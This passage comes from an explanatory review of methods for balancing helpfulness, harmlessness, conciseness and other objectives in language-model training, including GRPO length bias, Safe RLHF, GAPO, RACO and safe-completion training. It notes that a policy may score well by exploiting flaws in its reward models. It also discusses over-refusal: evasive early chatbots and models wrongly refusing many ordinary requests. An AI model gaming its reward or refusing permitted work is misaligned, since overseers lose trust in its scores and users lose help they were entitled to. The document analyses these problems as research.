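The length-only reward ignored content and peaked at a target length. Training on it worked about as well as training on the learned reward model on all three datasets. But length alone doesn't explain this result. On WebGPT, models trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. The judges may also have favored longer responses,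 so a win rate is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

Attempts to correct the bias had mixed results. A penalty on length stopped PPO from improving the reward on two of the datasets. On RLCD, it shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter responses won only 44% of comparisons with those of ordinary PPO. Removing preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often worked well on Stack, where the new responses averaged 148 tokens and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same step left the reward model barely better than chance on WebGPT and hardly changed the correlation with length on RLCD.

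*ODIN* (2024) instead changes the reward model to represent content quality separately from length. This improved the trade-off between score and verbosity with both PPO and another training algorithm.

Benchmarks also need to correct for length. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark with an automated judge, used to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. A statistical model predicts the judge's choices from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length, and is then used to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. But those voters may also favour long answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the bias is gone. Controlling for length can also overcorrect,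 since some answers are longer because they cover more.

### How GRPO makes wrong answers longer

Responses can grow longer even without a judge. In maths training, an automatic checker typically rewards a correct final answer and ignores length, yet responses often lengthen. Researchers have often read this as a sign that the model is learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to GRPO's formula.

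After GRPO calculates a response's advantage $A_i$, it averages the training signal over the response's tokens. With $|o_i|$ tokens, each one gets a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. For example:

| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

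Because GRPO divides by answer length, it encourages short correct answers more than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A model that can't solve a problem therefore learns to give longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, although PPO's own formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

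GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The standard deviation is 0.24 if one of 16 responses is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so a one-point difference in reward counts about twice as much on the harder question.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition maths problems and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose, so some of the growth was not due to the bias. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the rise in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy.

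Other work supports this account of the bias. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also compared training on correct and incorrect responses, and its findings about performance held with the corrected formula. The bias affected length but did not explain those differences in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate.

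Dr. GRPO may be less suitable for training with several rewards, because it drops the division by the standard deviation that GDPO relies on to keep them in balance. A developer who wanted both fixes could divide each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch instead of over each question's responses.

### The price of a long reasoning trace

Dr. GRPO removes an accidental incentive to write long wrong answers, but it does not reward brevity. Developers may still want shorter *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its answer, because every token takes time and computing power.

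Under a length penalty, extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough to offset the deduction. Suppose training deducts 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer earns 1 point. On an easy question, the model is right 98% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 99% with 4,000. On a hard one, it is right 10% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 50% with 4,000. The extra 3,000 tokens reduce the score by 0.06 points, so they are worthwhile only on the hard question. A model that can tell the questions apart loses one percentage point of accuracy on the easy one, while a model that shortens all its reasoning also loses 40 percentage points on the hard one.

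The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the effect of a conciseness reward on accuracy varies. Most of Lu and Jiang's models lost accuracy under such a reward, while DeepSeek-R1-7B gained some when GDPO rewarded short responses only if they were correct.

*RPO* (2026) also reports a gain in accuracy with a reward that accounts for length. It trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 on partial reasoning traces, repeating each run three times. With the length reward, both models were more accurate than with GRPO or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Without it, accuracy sometimes fell. The comparison with GRPO changes both the traces and the reward, so it can't isolate the length reward's effect. Training also cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and a model that learns to finish in time could gain accuracy for that reason alone.

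### What a shorter style leaves out

Outside maths, a short answer can be correct and still omit something the user needs. For example, the two-line painkiller answer has no room for warnings about alcohol and liver disease. In September 2026, Han, who works at the company ThakiCloud, measured a loss of this kind in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han used supervised training, with no reward, to make Qwen3.8-27B imitate 519 short Korean answers with few lists or headings. The median response shrank from about 1,480 characters to 152.

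Han then asked the models about securities and checked whether they volunteered standard disclosures, such as the warning that investors can lose their principal. One automatic detector found the expected disclosure in 27.6% of cases before the style training and 6.1% afterwards. With a looser detector, the rate fell from 36.4% to 14.0%. The training examples had not targeted disclosures.

To test whether brevity could explain the loss, Han told both models how long their answers should be. Han also tested a third model, which was trained after the style training to imitate answers containing the disclosures. The table shows the difference from the original model in percentage points.

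| Requested length | Style model, strict detector | Style model, loose detector | Disclosure model, strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.8 | −22.3 | +66.9 |
| 100 characters | −1.0 | −2.0 | +61.5 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 | +0.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 | −5.1 | +82.1 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 | −5.3 | +81.9 |

When both models aimed for the same length, most of the style model's disadvantage disappeared. At 100 and 200 characters, the remaining difference was within the margin of error. Asking the original model to be brief therefore reproduced most of the loss. Han notes that this does not prove brevity caused the style model's loss.

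The style training may also have made the model slightly less cautious. On questions about social groups where the right answer was "unknown", it named a group or person 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more often in three training runs. Models trained on the original long answers to the same prompts did so 1.4 to 1.6 points less often. Han tested whether length or the loss of hedging was responsible, but the results varied too much between runs to tell.

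The disclosure figures are somewhat uncertain because Han did not check either detector against human judgement, and the two detectors agreed much less on the style model's answers than on the disclosure model's. The stored records are also not enough to confirm which model answered the disclosure prompts. The study is a preprint about one model in one language.

Even so, the disclosure model shows that a short answer can include the warnings. When Han asked for 800 characters, the disclosure model's median answer was 620 characters long, compared with 1,062 for the original model, yet the disclosure model included the expected disclosures far more often.

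## Training methods that keep the objectives apart

When a summed reward lets one objective crowd out another, developers can keep the scores separate for longer or combine them differently. COVER and GDPO still use a weighted sum but adjust its weights or rescale its scores. Other methods limit one objective, combine the updates instead of the scores, produce several models, or change the criteria for a good answer.

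Any of these methods can help either by moving the Pareto front outward, so that one objective improves without making the others worse, or by choosing a different point on the same front. Suppose training on a weighted sum produces a model that scores 7 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and a new method produces one that scores 6 and 7. Different weights might have given the same scores. Even scores of 8 and 7 would not prove that the front had moved, because the weighted sum may have been badly tuned. A fair comparison requires trying many weights for the baseline and tuning it as carefully as the new method.

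### A limit on harm instead of a weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness and harmlessness, starting with the data labels. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

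An ordinary reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, so zero marks the boundary between them. In an ordinary reward model, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Under the cost model's training formula, a cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted 5% chance that the answer is harmful.

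Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Training can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C(x,y)]\le\ell,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ the cost and $\ell$ the limit. To enforce the limit, they used a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm. Training repeats these steps:

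1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. PPO updates the policy to increase $R-\lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a high price doesn't make the updates larger.
3. The algorithm compares the recent average cost $\bar C$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar C-\ell).$$

The weight on harmlessness, $\lambda$, rises when answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safer than the limit requires. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.01 and the limit was 0. If the average harm score had stayed at 5, $\lambda$ would have reached 1.05 after one adjustment and 1.94 after ten. Harmlessness would then have had about two thirds of the total weight, up from half.

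Each update still uses a weighted sum, but the developer chooses a limit and the algorithm searches for the weight. This helps on the flat stretches of a Pareto front. In Lu and colleagues' example with two states, a developer who wanted average scores of (9.5, 5) could set the weight correctly and still get (12.5, 2). Requiring at least 5 on the second objective rules out (12.5, 2).

If policies can be mixed freely, the best policy under a limit on an average score is also a best policy for some fixed weighting of the objectives, so the limit doesn't make new trade-offs possible. Any advantage over a well-chosen fixed weighting must then come from control over the trade-off or from how training proceeds.

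Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on $R-\nu C$ at fixed values of $\nu$ (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

Testing seven fixed weights makes this baseline more thorough than most, but the useful range lies somewhere between 0.5 and 5, and only two of the seven fall inside it. Safe RLHF also has settings of its own, and Dai and colleagues varied them over three rounds of training, using two limits (0, then −3), two starting values for $\lambda$ and two step sizes. The result is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weight during training works better than roughly guessing a fixed one, but weaker evidence that it improved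 the best achievable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. We can't attribute all of these gains to the multiplier, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model.

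Labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately probably helped too. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give a single overall preference for the first-round answers, then trained a model on those preferences with ordinary PPO. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time on overall preferences, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Ranking the two qualities separately seems easier, although it requires more labels and training.

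Because the limit applies to the average cost, a model can satisfy it and still give some seriously harmful answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The limit also depends on the cost model, which was wrong about whether an answer was safe or harmful for about 14% to 15% of test answers in the second and third rounds.

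*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes MOPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. MOPO maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. It estimates those other objectives cautiously, because a limited dataset can make a model look better than it is.

MOPO's minimum levels can fall during training. Nobody knows in advance which levels are achievable, so the algorithm regularly resets each minimum to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the model starts at 0.60 on harmlessness, the first minimum is 0.54. If the model then drops to each new minimum, the fifth is only 0.35. A developer who needs a guaranteed level of harmlessness would have to keep the minimum fixed.

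### Combining updates instead of scores

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *gradient* of an objective is the direction of change that improves it fastest. Training on a weighted sum of rewards adds their gradients with the same weights, and the resulting change can make the model worse on one of the objectives.

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, suppose the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1). Their equally weighted average is (1.5, 0.5). A small step along this average changes harmlessness in proportion to $-1\times1.5+1\times0.5=-1$, so harmlessness declines.

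The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) takes a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with the weights chosen to make the average as short as possible. If the average isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no small step can improve them all, and the model is *Pareto stationary*. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are some models below the front, and training can get stuck at one of them.

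MGDA improves every objective by the same number of points at each step. This slows progress on objectives that still need large improvements, and it makes the result depend on the units. If harmlessness is scored out of 100 instead of 10, a gain of one point is only a tenth as much improvement.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which rescales the gradients before combining them. The standard version divides each gradient by its length, so units no longer matter, and then finds the shortest combination. Objectives with longer gradients, which often have more room for improvement, then improve faster. A second version divides by the square of the length, which strengthens this effect but makes the result depend on units again. The table compares steps of the same small length in the example.

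| Method | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | +3.8 | −0.6 |
| MGDA | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GAPO, standard version | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A weighted sum with 74% of the weight on harmlessness would have taken the same step as GAPO. GAPO's advantage is that it recalculates the weights as the gradients change.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The scores below are for prompts from the dataset they trained on. Higher is better in every column.

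| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, standard version | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The model trained on safety alone was harmless 99.48% of the time because it refused most prompts. GAPO kept much of the gain in helpfulness and still made the model safer. It scored better than MGDA and Safe RLHF on both objectives, so its advantage over them did not come from trading one objective for the other.

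However, the comparison with Safe RLHF is unfair. The starting model's average cost of −1.78 already met Li and colleagues' limit of zero, so the weight on the harm penalty fell quickly and training concentrated on helpfulness. Li and colleagues suspect this was the cause, but treat it as a weakness of the method. A stricter limit, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, would have kept training the model to be harmless.

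The comparison with weighted sums is more informative. Li and colleagues trained models with a version of GAPO that accepts preference weights and with an ordinary weighted sum, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. GAPO seems to have moved the middle of the Pareto front outward but not its ends. The same weight means different things in the two methods, so the overall shape of the fronts matters more than the comparison at any single weight.

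Training on both objectives can produce a higher helpfulness score than training on helpfulness alone. On HH-RLHF prompts, which neither model had trained on, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness and the helpfulness-only model scored 9.44. This could not happen if the helpfulness-only model had reached its optimum and the scores carried over perfectly to new prompts, so some of the apparent conflict between the objectives must come from training or generalisation.

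The scores came from the same reward and cost models that Li and colleagues used in training, so the policy may have scored well by exploiting flaws in those models. As a check, GPT-4o judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones, and again preferred GAPO to Safe RLHF. The results cover only one starting model. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the objectives' weights from the gradients of the model's last layer alone, so the guarantee that each step helps every objective holds only approximately.

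*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a version of this kind of method that needs less computation. It replaces the search for the shortest combined gradient with a much simpler problem about the responses' advantages. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then weights the rest to make their total as small as possible. This total equals the smallest advantage. For example, a film review with advantages of 2 for positive sentiment and 0.5 for length gets a combined advantage of 0.5.

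If PAMA applies this rule to each response separately, it encourages only responses that do better than expected on every objective. Suppose a model gives three replies equally often, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The average on each objective is 4.7, and no reply beats both averages, so the model learns nothing, even though dropping the (4, 4) reply would raise both averages to 5. So a zero update doesn't prove that the model has reached the front. This could also be why one of Lu and Jiang's models failed to learn the task with PAMA, since few of its responses would have been unusually accurate, clear and short at the same time.

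He and Maghsudi estimate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, older methods need about $10^{12}$ operations to choose the weights, while PAMA needs ten. The rest of training takes about as much compute as ordinary PPO, and they could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

The evidence on quality is thinner. Three tests, on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, used PAMA to train for longer responses that were also more positive, funnier or more harmless. PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate form of MGDA. But He and Maghsudi plot only one weighted sum per test, not a range of weights, and in the smallest test the weighted sum barely made the reviews longer. Length is one of the easiest things to teach a model, so this baseline was probably poorly tuned. None of the tests rewarded conciseness, although the paper's first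 example of a conflict is between informativeness and conciseness.

### Conflicting preferences without a reward model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, extended gradient combination to DPO. Ordinary DPO needs one winner per pair of responses, but their method, RACO, records a winner for each objective, so the same summary can win on quality and lose on conciseness. Each objective then has its own DPO loss and gradient.

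RACO starts with the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and shifts it towards the objective that would gain least. A setting called the radius limits the shift. The shift can go too far towards an objective that the user considers unimportant, so RACO also caps each objective's share of the shift at its original weight.

In the two-parameter example with equal weights, the step is +3.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for harmlessness. A radius of 0.4 changes it to +3.0 and −0.1, and a radius of 0.8 changes it to +1.6 and +0.5, almost the same as GAPO. RACO can therefore still make one objective worse if the radius is small.

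Chen and colleagues first trained models on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels decided which summary was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. They compared RACO with two methods that don't use a reward model, AMoPO and DPO with a weighted loss. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama3-8B's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise. Across five sets of weights, RACO gave the best set of trade-offs between quality and conciseness on both Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

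That test measured how strongly the models favoured the winning summary in existing pairs, which may not reflect what they write themselves. In a second test, on the trade-off between quality and faithfulness, other models scored newly written summaries, and RACO again had the better front.

The results for helpfulness against harmlessness were less consistent. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the two baselines on four starting models, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rate ranged from 53% to 77% across the eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. With equal weights, the range was 47% to 71%, and RACO won less than half the time in three comparisons. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points, so several differences could be due to chance.

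All the methods used the same weights for the objectives, but Chen and colleagues also tuned RACO's radius for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8. A plain weighted loss has no equivalent setting. On one model, changing the radius between 0.35 and 0.45 had little effect on RACO's results, which makes it less likely that tuning alone explains them.

Another reason for caution is a proof in the RACO paper that wherever RACO settles, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero. Plain training could therefore have stopped there too. If RACO moves the front, it does so by guiding training to better end points among those already possible.

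### Several models, or one adjustable model

Other methods postpone the choice of how to weight the objectives until someone uses the model. The simplest is to train a separate model for each objective or compromise and then pick one, but storing many large models takes a lot of space.

*Rewarded soups*, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need only one specialist per objective. Developers start each specialist from the same model, train it on its own reward, and then average the specialists' parameters. With 60% of the helpfulness specialist and 40% of the harmlessness specialist, each parameter is

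$$\theta=0.6\,\theta_{\text{helpful}}+0.4\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Changing the shares takes no further training. (Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF is a related way to limit capability loss.)

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the fronts of both GAPO and ordinary weighted sums were better than the soups' front everywhere. The soups had to combine a model that was harmful most of the time with one that refused most prompts, and averaging parameters does not teach a model when each behaviour is appropriate. Two less extreme specialists might have worked better. These results favour a separate training run for each set of weights, but with dozens of sets the soups would need far less compute.

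*Weight-conditioned models* learn from examples with many balances between the objectives, so a user or developer can change a single model's behaviour by specifying a new balance. Two recent examples are Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which includes rewards in the model's input, and PARM. Training has to cover the full range of balances, and the model needs enough capacity to handle them all.

Agnihotri and colleagues object that people seldom think in such terms and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. They compared both methods with MOPO, which needs no such input after training. This table shows normalised scores on three objectives for Zephyr-7B and includes two models trained on a single reward.

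| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | 0.42 | −0.92 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

MOPO did better than RiC on all three objectives. It scored higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness, which looks like a different trade-off of similar quality. PARM's three scores are closer together, although Agnihotri and colleagues say MOPO achieved the most balanced trade-off. In tests with two objectives, they used the weight-conditioned models' best result over several inputs, which favours these baselines. MOPO often scored higher, but sometimes only slightly. On the smallest model, it scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, against 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM, and results varied between runs by more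 than these differences.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, propose training a model to give varied answers, so that each user can pick the one they prefer. In their example, each answer is a number $y$ from 0 to 1. One user's reward is $1-y^2$, which is highest at 0, and another's is $1-(1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. Training on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards leads the model to answer 0.5 every time, which gives both users a reward of 0.75.

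If each user can choose between two answers, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. The better of two answers is then worth 0.83 on average to either user, which is more than the compromise gives them. A user who sees only one answer gets 0.67 on average, which is less than the compromise. The method therefore requires extra computing every time someone uses the model, and a person or reward model that chooses well. Letting users choose is reasonable for matters of taste, but a user who wants a harmful answer would choose the harmful one.

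### Changing the criteria for a good answer

A *rubric reward* replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria, which a language model usually checks one by one. For the painkiller question, a rubric might give 3 points for the correct daily limit, 3 for a warning about overdose, 2 for saying where to get help and 2 for staying under 80 words. Another question would have its own list, so the developer doesn't have to use the same weights for every request.

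Rubrics make a judge less likely to overlook a missing fact because an answer is fluent. Song and colleagues' experiment on summaries supports this, although it used a general checking procedure instead of a separate rubric for each prompt. The same judge gave more useful feedback when it checked individual sentences and key facts, without more training pairs, so better measurement probably improved the best available trade-offs between objectives.

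The points in a rubric still add up to one number. In the painkiller rubric, an answer without the overdose warning can score 7 out of 10 and beat one that includes the warning but is long-winded, gives the wrong daily limit and doesn't say where to get help. A developer who considers the warning essential can make it a condition for getting any points, just as Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct. Someone also has to write the criteria and check that the judge applies them properly, and a quality left out of the criteria earns no points.

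OpenAI's 2025 paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes safe-completion training, which focuses on whether a model's answer is safe rather than whether the request is harmful. Earlier refusal training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training penalises answers that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being useful. A refusal can also earn a reward if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

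The painkiller replies illustrate the difference. Suppose the model gives the most helpful reply that meets a minimum harmlessness score:

| Minimum harmlessness | Reply chosen | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full answer | 9 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | Answer with a warning | 7 | 7 |
| 8 or 9 | Refusal | 2 | 9 |

A model that can only comply or refuse is limited to the responses in the first and last rows. Safe-completion training adds the response in the middle row. For the question about igniting a firework display, the model could explain general safety precautions and leave out details that would help someone build a bomb.

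A limit on each answer can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. For example, three answers might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and a second objective. Requiring at least 4 on the second objective rules out the first answer, and (4, 4) is the more helpful of the remaining two. Safe RLHF's limit does not do this, because it applies to the average across answers.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. That comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the new reward, because the models differ in many other ways. If the old training never rewarded partial answers, some of the gain probably came from reaching a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that was already achievable. The approach also relies on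 the judge to recognise when an answer is safe, which is difficult when several harmless-looking answers add up to dangerous instructions.

### Someone still has to choose

None of these methods can work out how much helpfulness a gain in harmlessness is worth. Each one leaves that decision to a person, though sometimes in a less obvious form:

| Method | What someone has to set |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | The limit on average cost |
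| MOPO | The primary objective and how far the others may fall |
| GAPO | How to rescale the gradients, and any preference weights |
| PAMA | The scale of each reward |
| RACO | The weights and the radius |
| Rewarded soups and weight-conditioned models | The balance for each use |
| Rubric rewards | The criteria and their points |
| Safe-completion training | The safety rules and the penalties for breaking them |

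A fair objection is that these methods replace one difficult choice with another. A developer who doesn't know the right weight may not know the right limit either, and a method that appears to balance the objectives automatically can hide a choice someone made. MGDA, for example, needs no weights, but its balance changes with the units of the scores.

People can inspect and change an explicit balance between objectives. When the balance was only implicit, Bai and colleagues had to investigate why their early chatbots were so evasive. Li and colleagues, by contrast, could see straight away why Safe RLHF had probably failed to make Mistral-7B safer, since the model already met the stated limit. Changing that limit requires changing one number and training again, with no new labels.

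This reply is strongest when the people affected can understand the number. "No more than one harmful answer in a thousand" is easier to debate than an average cost of −3 or a radius of 0.4. People outside the company also need to know what it chose. OpenAI's accounts of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, left out the reward weights.

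## Is the cost inherent or a product of the reward design?

When training improves one objective at the expense of another, developers may be able to remove the loss if it comes from the reward or the training method, but if the two objectives really conflict, better training can only move the loss from one to the other.

### The argument from conflicting requests

The argument that helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict has three steps:

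1. Some people ask for things that a harmless model should not provide, such as instructions for poisoning a neighbour.
2. Helpfulness means giving people what they ask for.
3. On those requests, therefore, a model can become more helpful only by becoming less harmless.

People do make such requests, and a model trained to follow instructions gets better at fulfilling them. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when they asked for toxic text.

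The size of the cost depends on how common these requests are. Most of the harms that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers looked for were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to allow a comparison between models. This suggests that few customers were asking for harmful things, but the evidence is weak because the labellers flagged outputs, not requests.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is for something no model should provide, and refusing it scores 2 for helpfulness while complying would score 9. Refusing all such requests lowers average helpfulness by only 0.007 points. If the training also makes the model refuse 5% of all other requests, the average falls by another 0.35 points, 50 times as much, and this second loss doesn't necessarily follow from the argument. Developers still can't ignore rare harmful requests, because answering them can do serious damage. Such requests are also far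 more common in some training data than in this example. In Bai and colleagues' main dataset, nearly a third of the comparisons were about harmlessness.

Some conflicts arise because the model doesn't know who is asking. Someone with a headache and someone thinking of self-harm may type the same words about painkillers, and changing the reward can't help the model tell them apart. A follow-up question might help, though it takes the user's time and people can lie.

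The definition of helpfulness is easier to dispute. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to act on the user's intentions, and during training they put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful. Defined this way, helpfulness necessarily conflicts with harmlessness on such requests. If helpfulness instead means serving the user's interests, steering a suicidal person away from a lethal dose can be helpful. The conflict remains when the victim is somebody else, since a user who wants to poison someone may be better off with instructions for doing it.

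A broader definition of helpfulness can also hide a loss. If a refusal counts as helpful whenever the model considers a request harmful, the model can wrongly refuse thousands of requests without lowering its helpfulness score. Harm is also hard to define because it depends on how people use the output. Ouyang and colleagues point out that toxic text could help someone train a toxicity detector. They stopped asking labellers whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation.

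Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only for a model that already gives the best replies available. A model that gives the vague painkiller reply (5 for helpfulness, 6 for harmlessness) can improve on both by switching to the answer with a warning (7 and 7). Safe-completion training tries to reward such intermediate replies. A conflict between the objectives on questions about poisons also doesn't imply any loss on questions about recipes, because an ideal policy could answer each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so training on the poison questions can make its recipe answers worse, even though the objectives don't require this.

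Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the much broader claim that no feasible training procedure can both represent a large, diverse population closely and remain robust to attacks and changing conditions. They call RLHF's failures "computational necessities". Their definitions don't include helpfulness or harmlessness, so the result can't establish whether those two conflict. Their definition of representativeness is also weak. It requires only an accurate estimate of a policy's average value to people, so a policy that ignores 30% of them could satisfy it.

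### How much does geometry make unavoidable?

Young's geometric theory, which treats qualities as directions inside a model and training as a step of length at most $B$, tries to separate an unavoidable capability loss from one that larger models would not have. If $v$ is the safety direction, with length 1, and $P_Cv$ is its projection onto the space that the capability directions span, the *tax rate* is

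$$\tau=\lVert P_Cv\rVert^2.$$

With one capability, $\tau$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. For example, a cosine of 0.3 gives a tax rate of 0.09. Since $\sqrt{0.91}$ is about 0.95, the developer can get about 95% of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability.

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which shows whether the two qualities conflict or help each other:

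| | Cosine of −0.3 | Cosine of +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Safety gain with capability unchanged | $0.95B$ | $0.95B$ |
| Capability change at the full safety gain, $B$ | $-0.3B$ | $+0.3B$ |

With a cosine of +0.3, the step that is best for safety also improves capability, so nobody would want to hold capability fixed. Calling 0.09 a tax rate makes sense only in the first column.

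Young's trade-off formula, given in the first section, shows how much capability a developer gives up for the last 5% of safety when the two conflict. At a cosine of −0.3, accepting a capability loss of $0.1B$ raises the safety gain from $0.95B$ to $0.98B$. Getting the remaining $0.02B$ means losing another $0.2B$ of capability. A developer who insists on maximum safety therefore loses three times as much capability as one who stops at $0.98B$.

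Small overlaps also add up. If ten capabilities are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with safety, the combined tax rate is 0.9. Keeping all ten unchanged leaves only 32% of the maximum safety gain.

Young then splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau=\tau_0+R(d),$$

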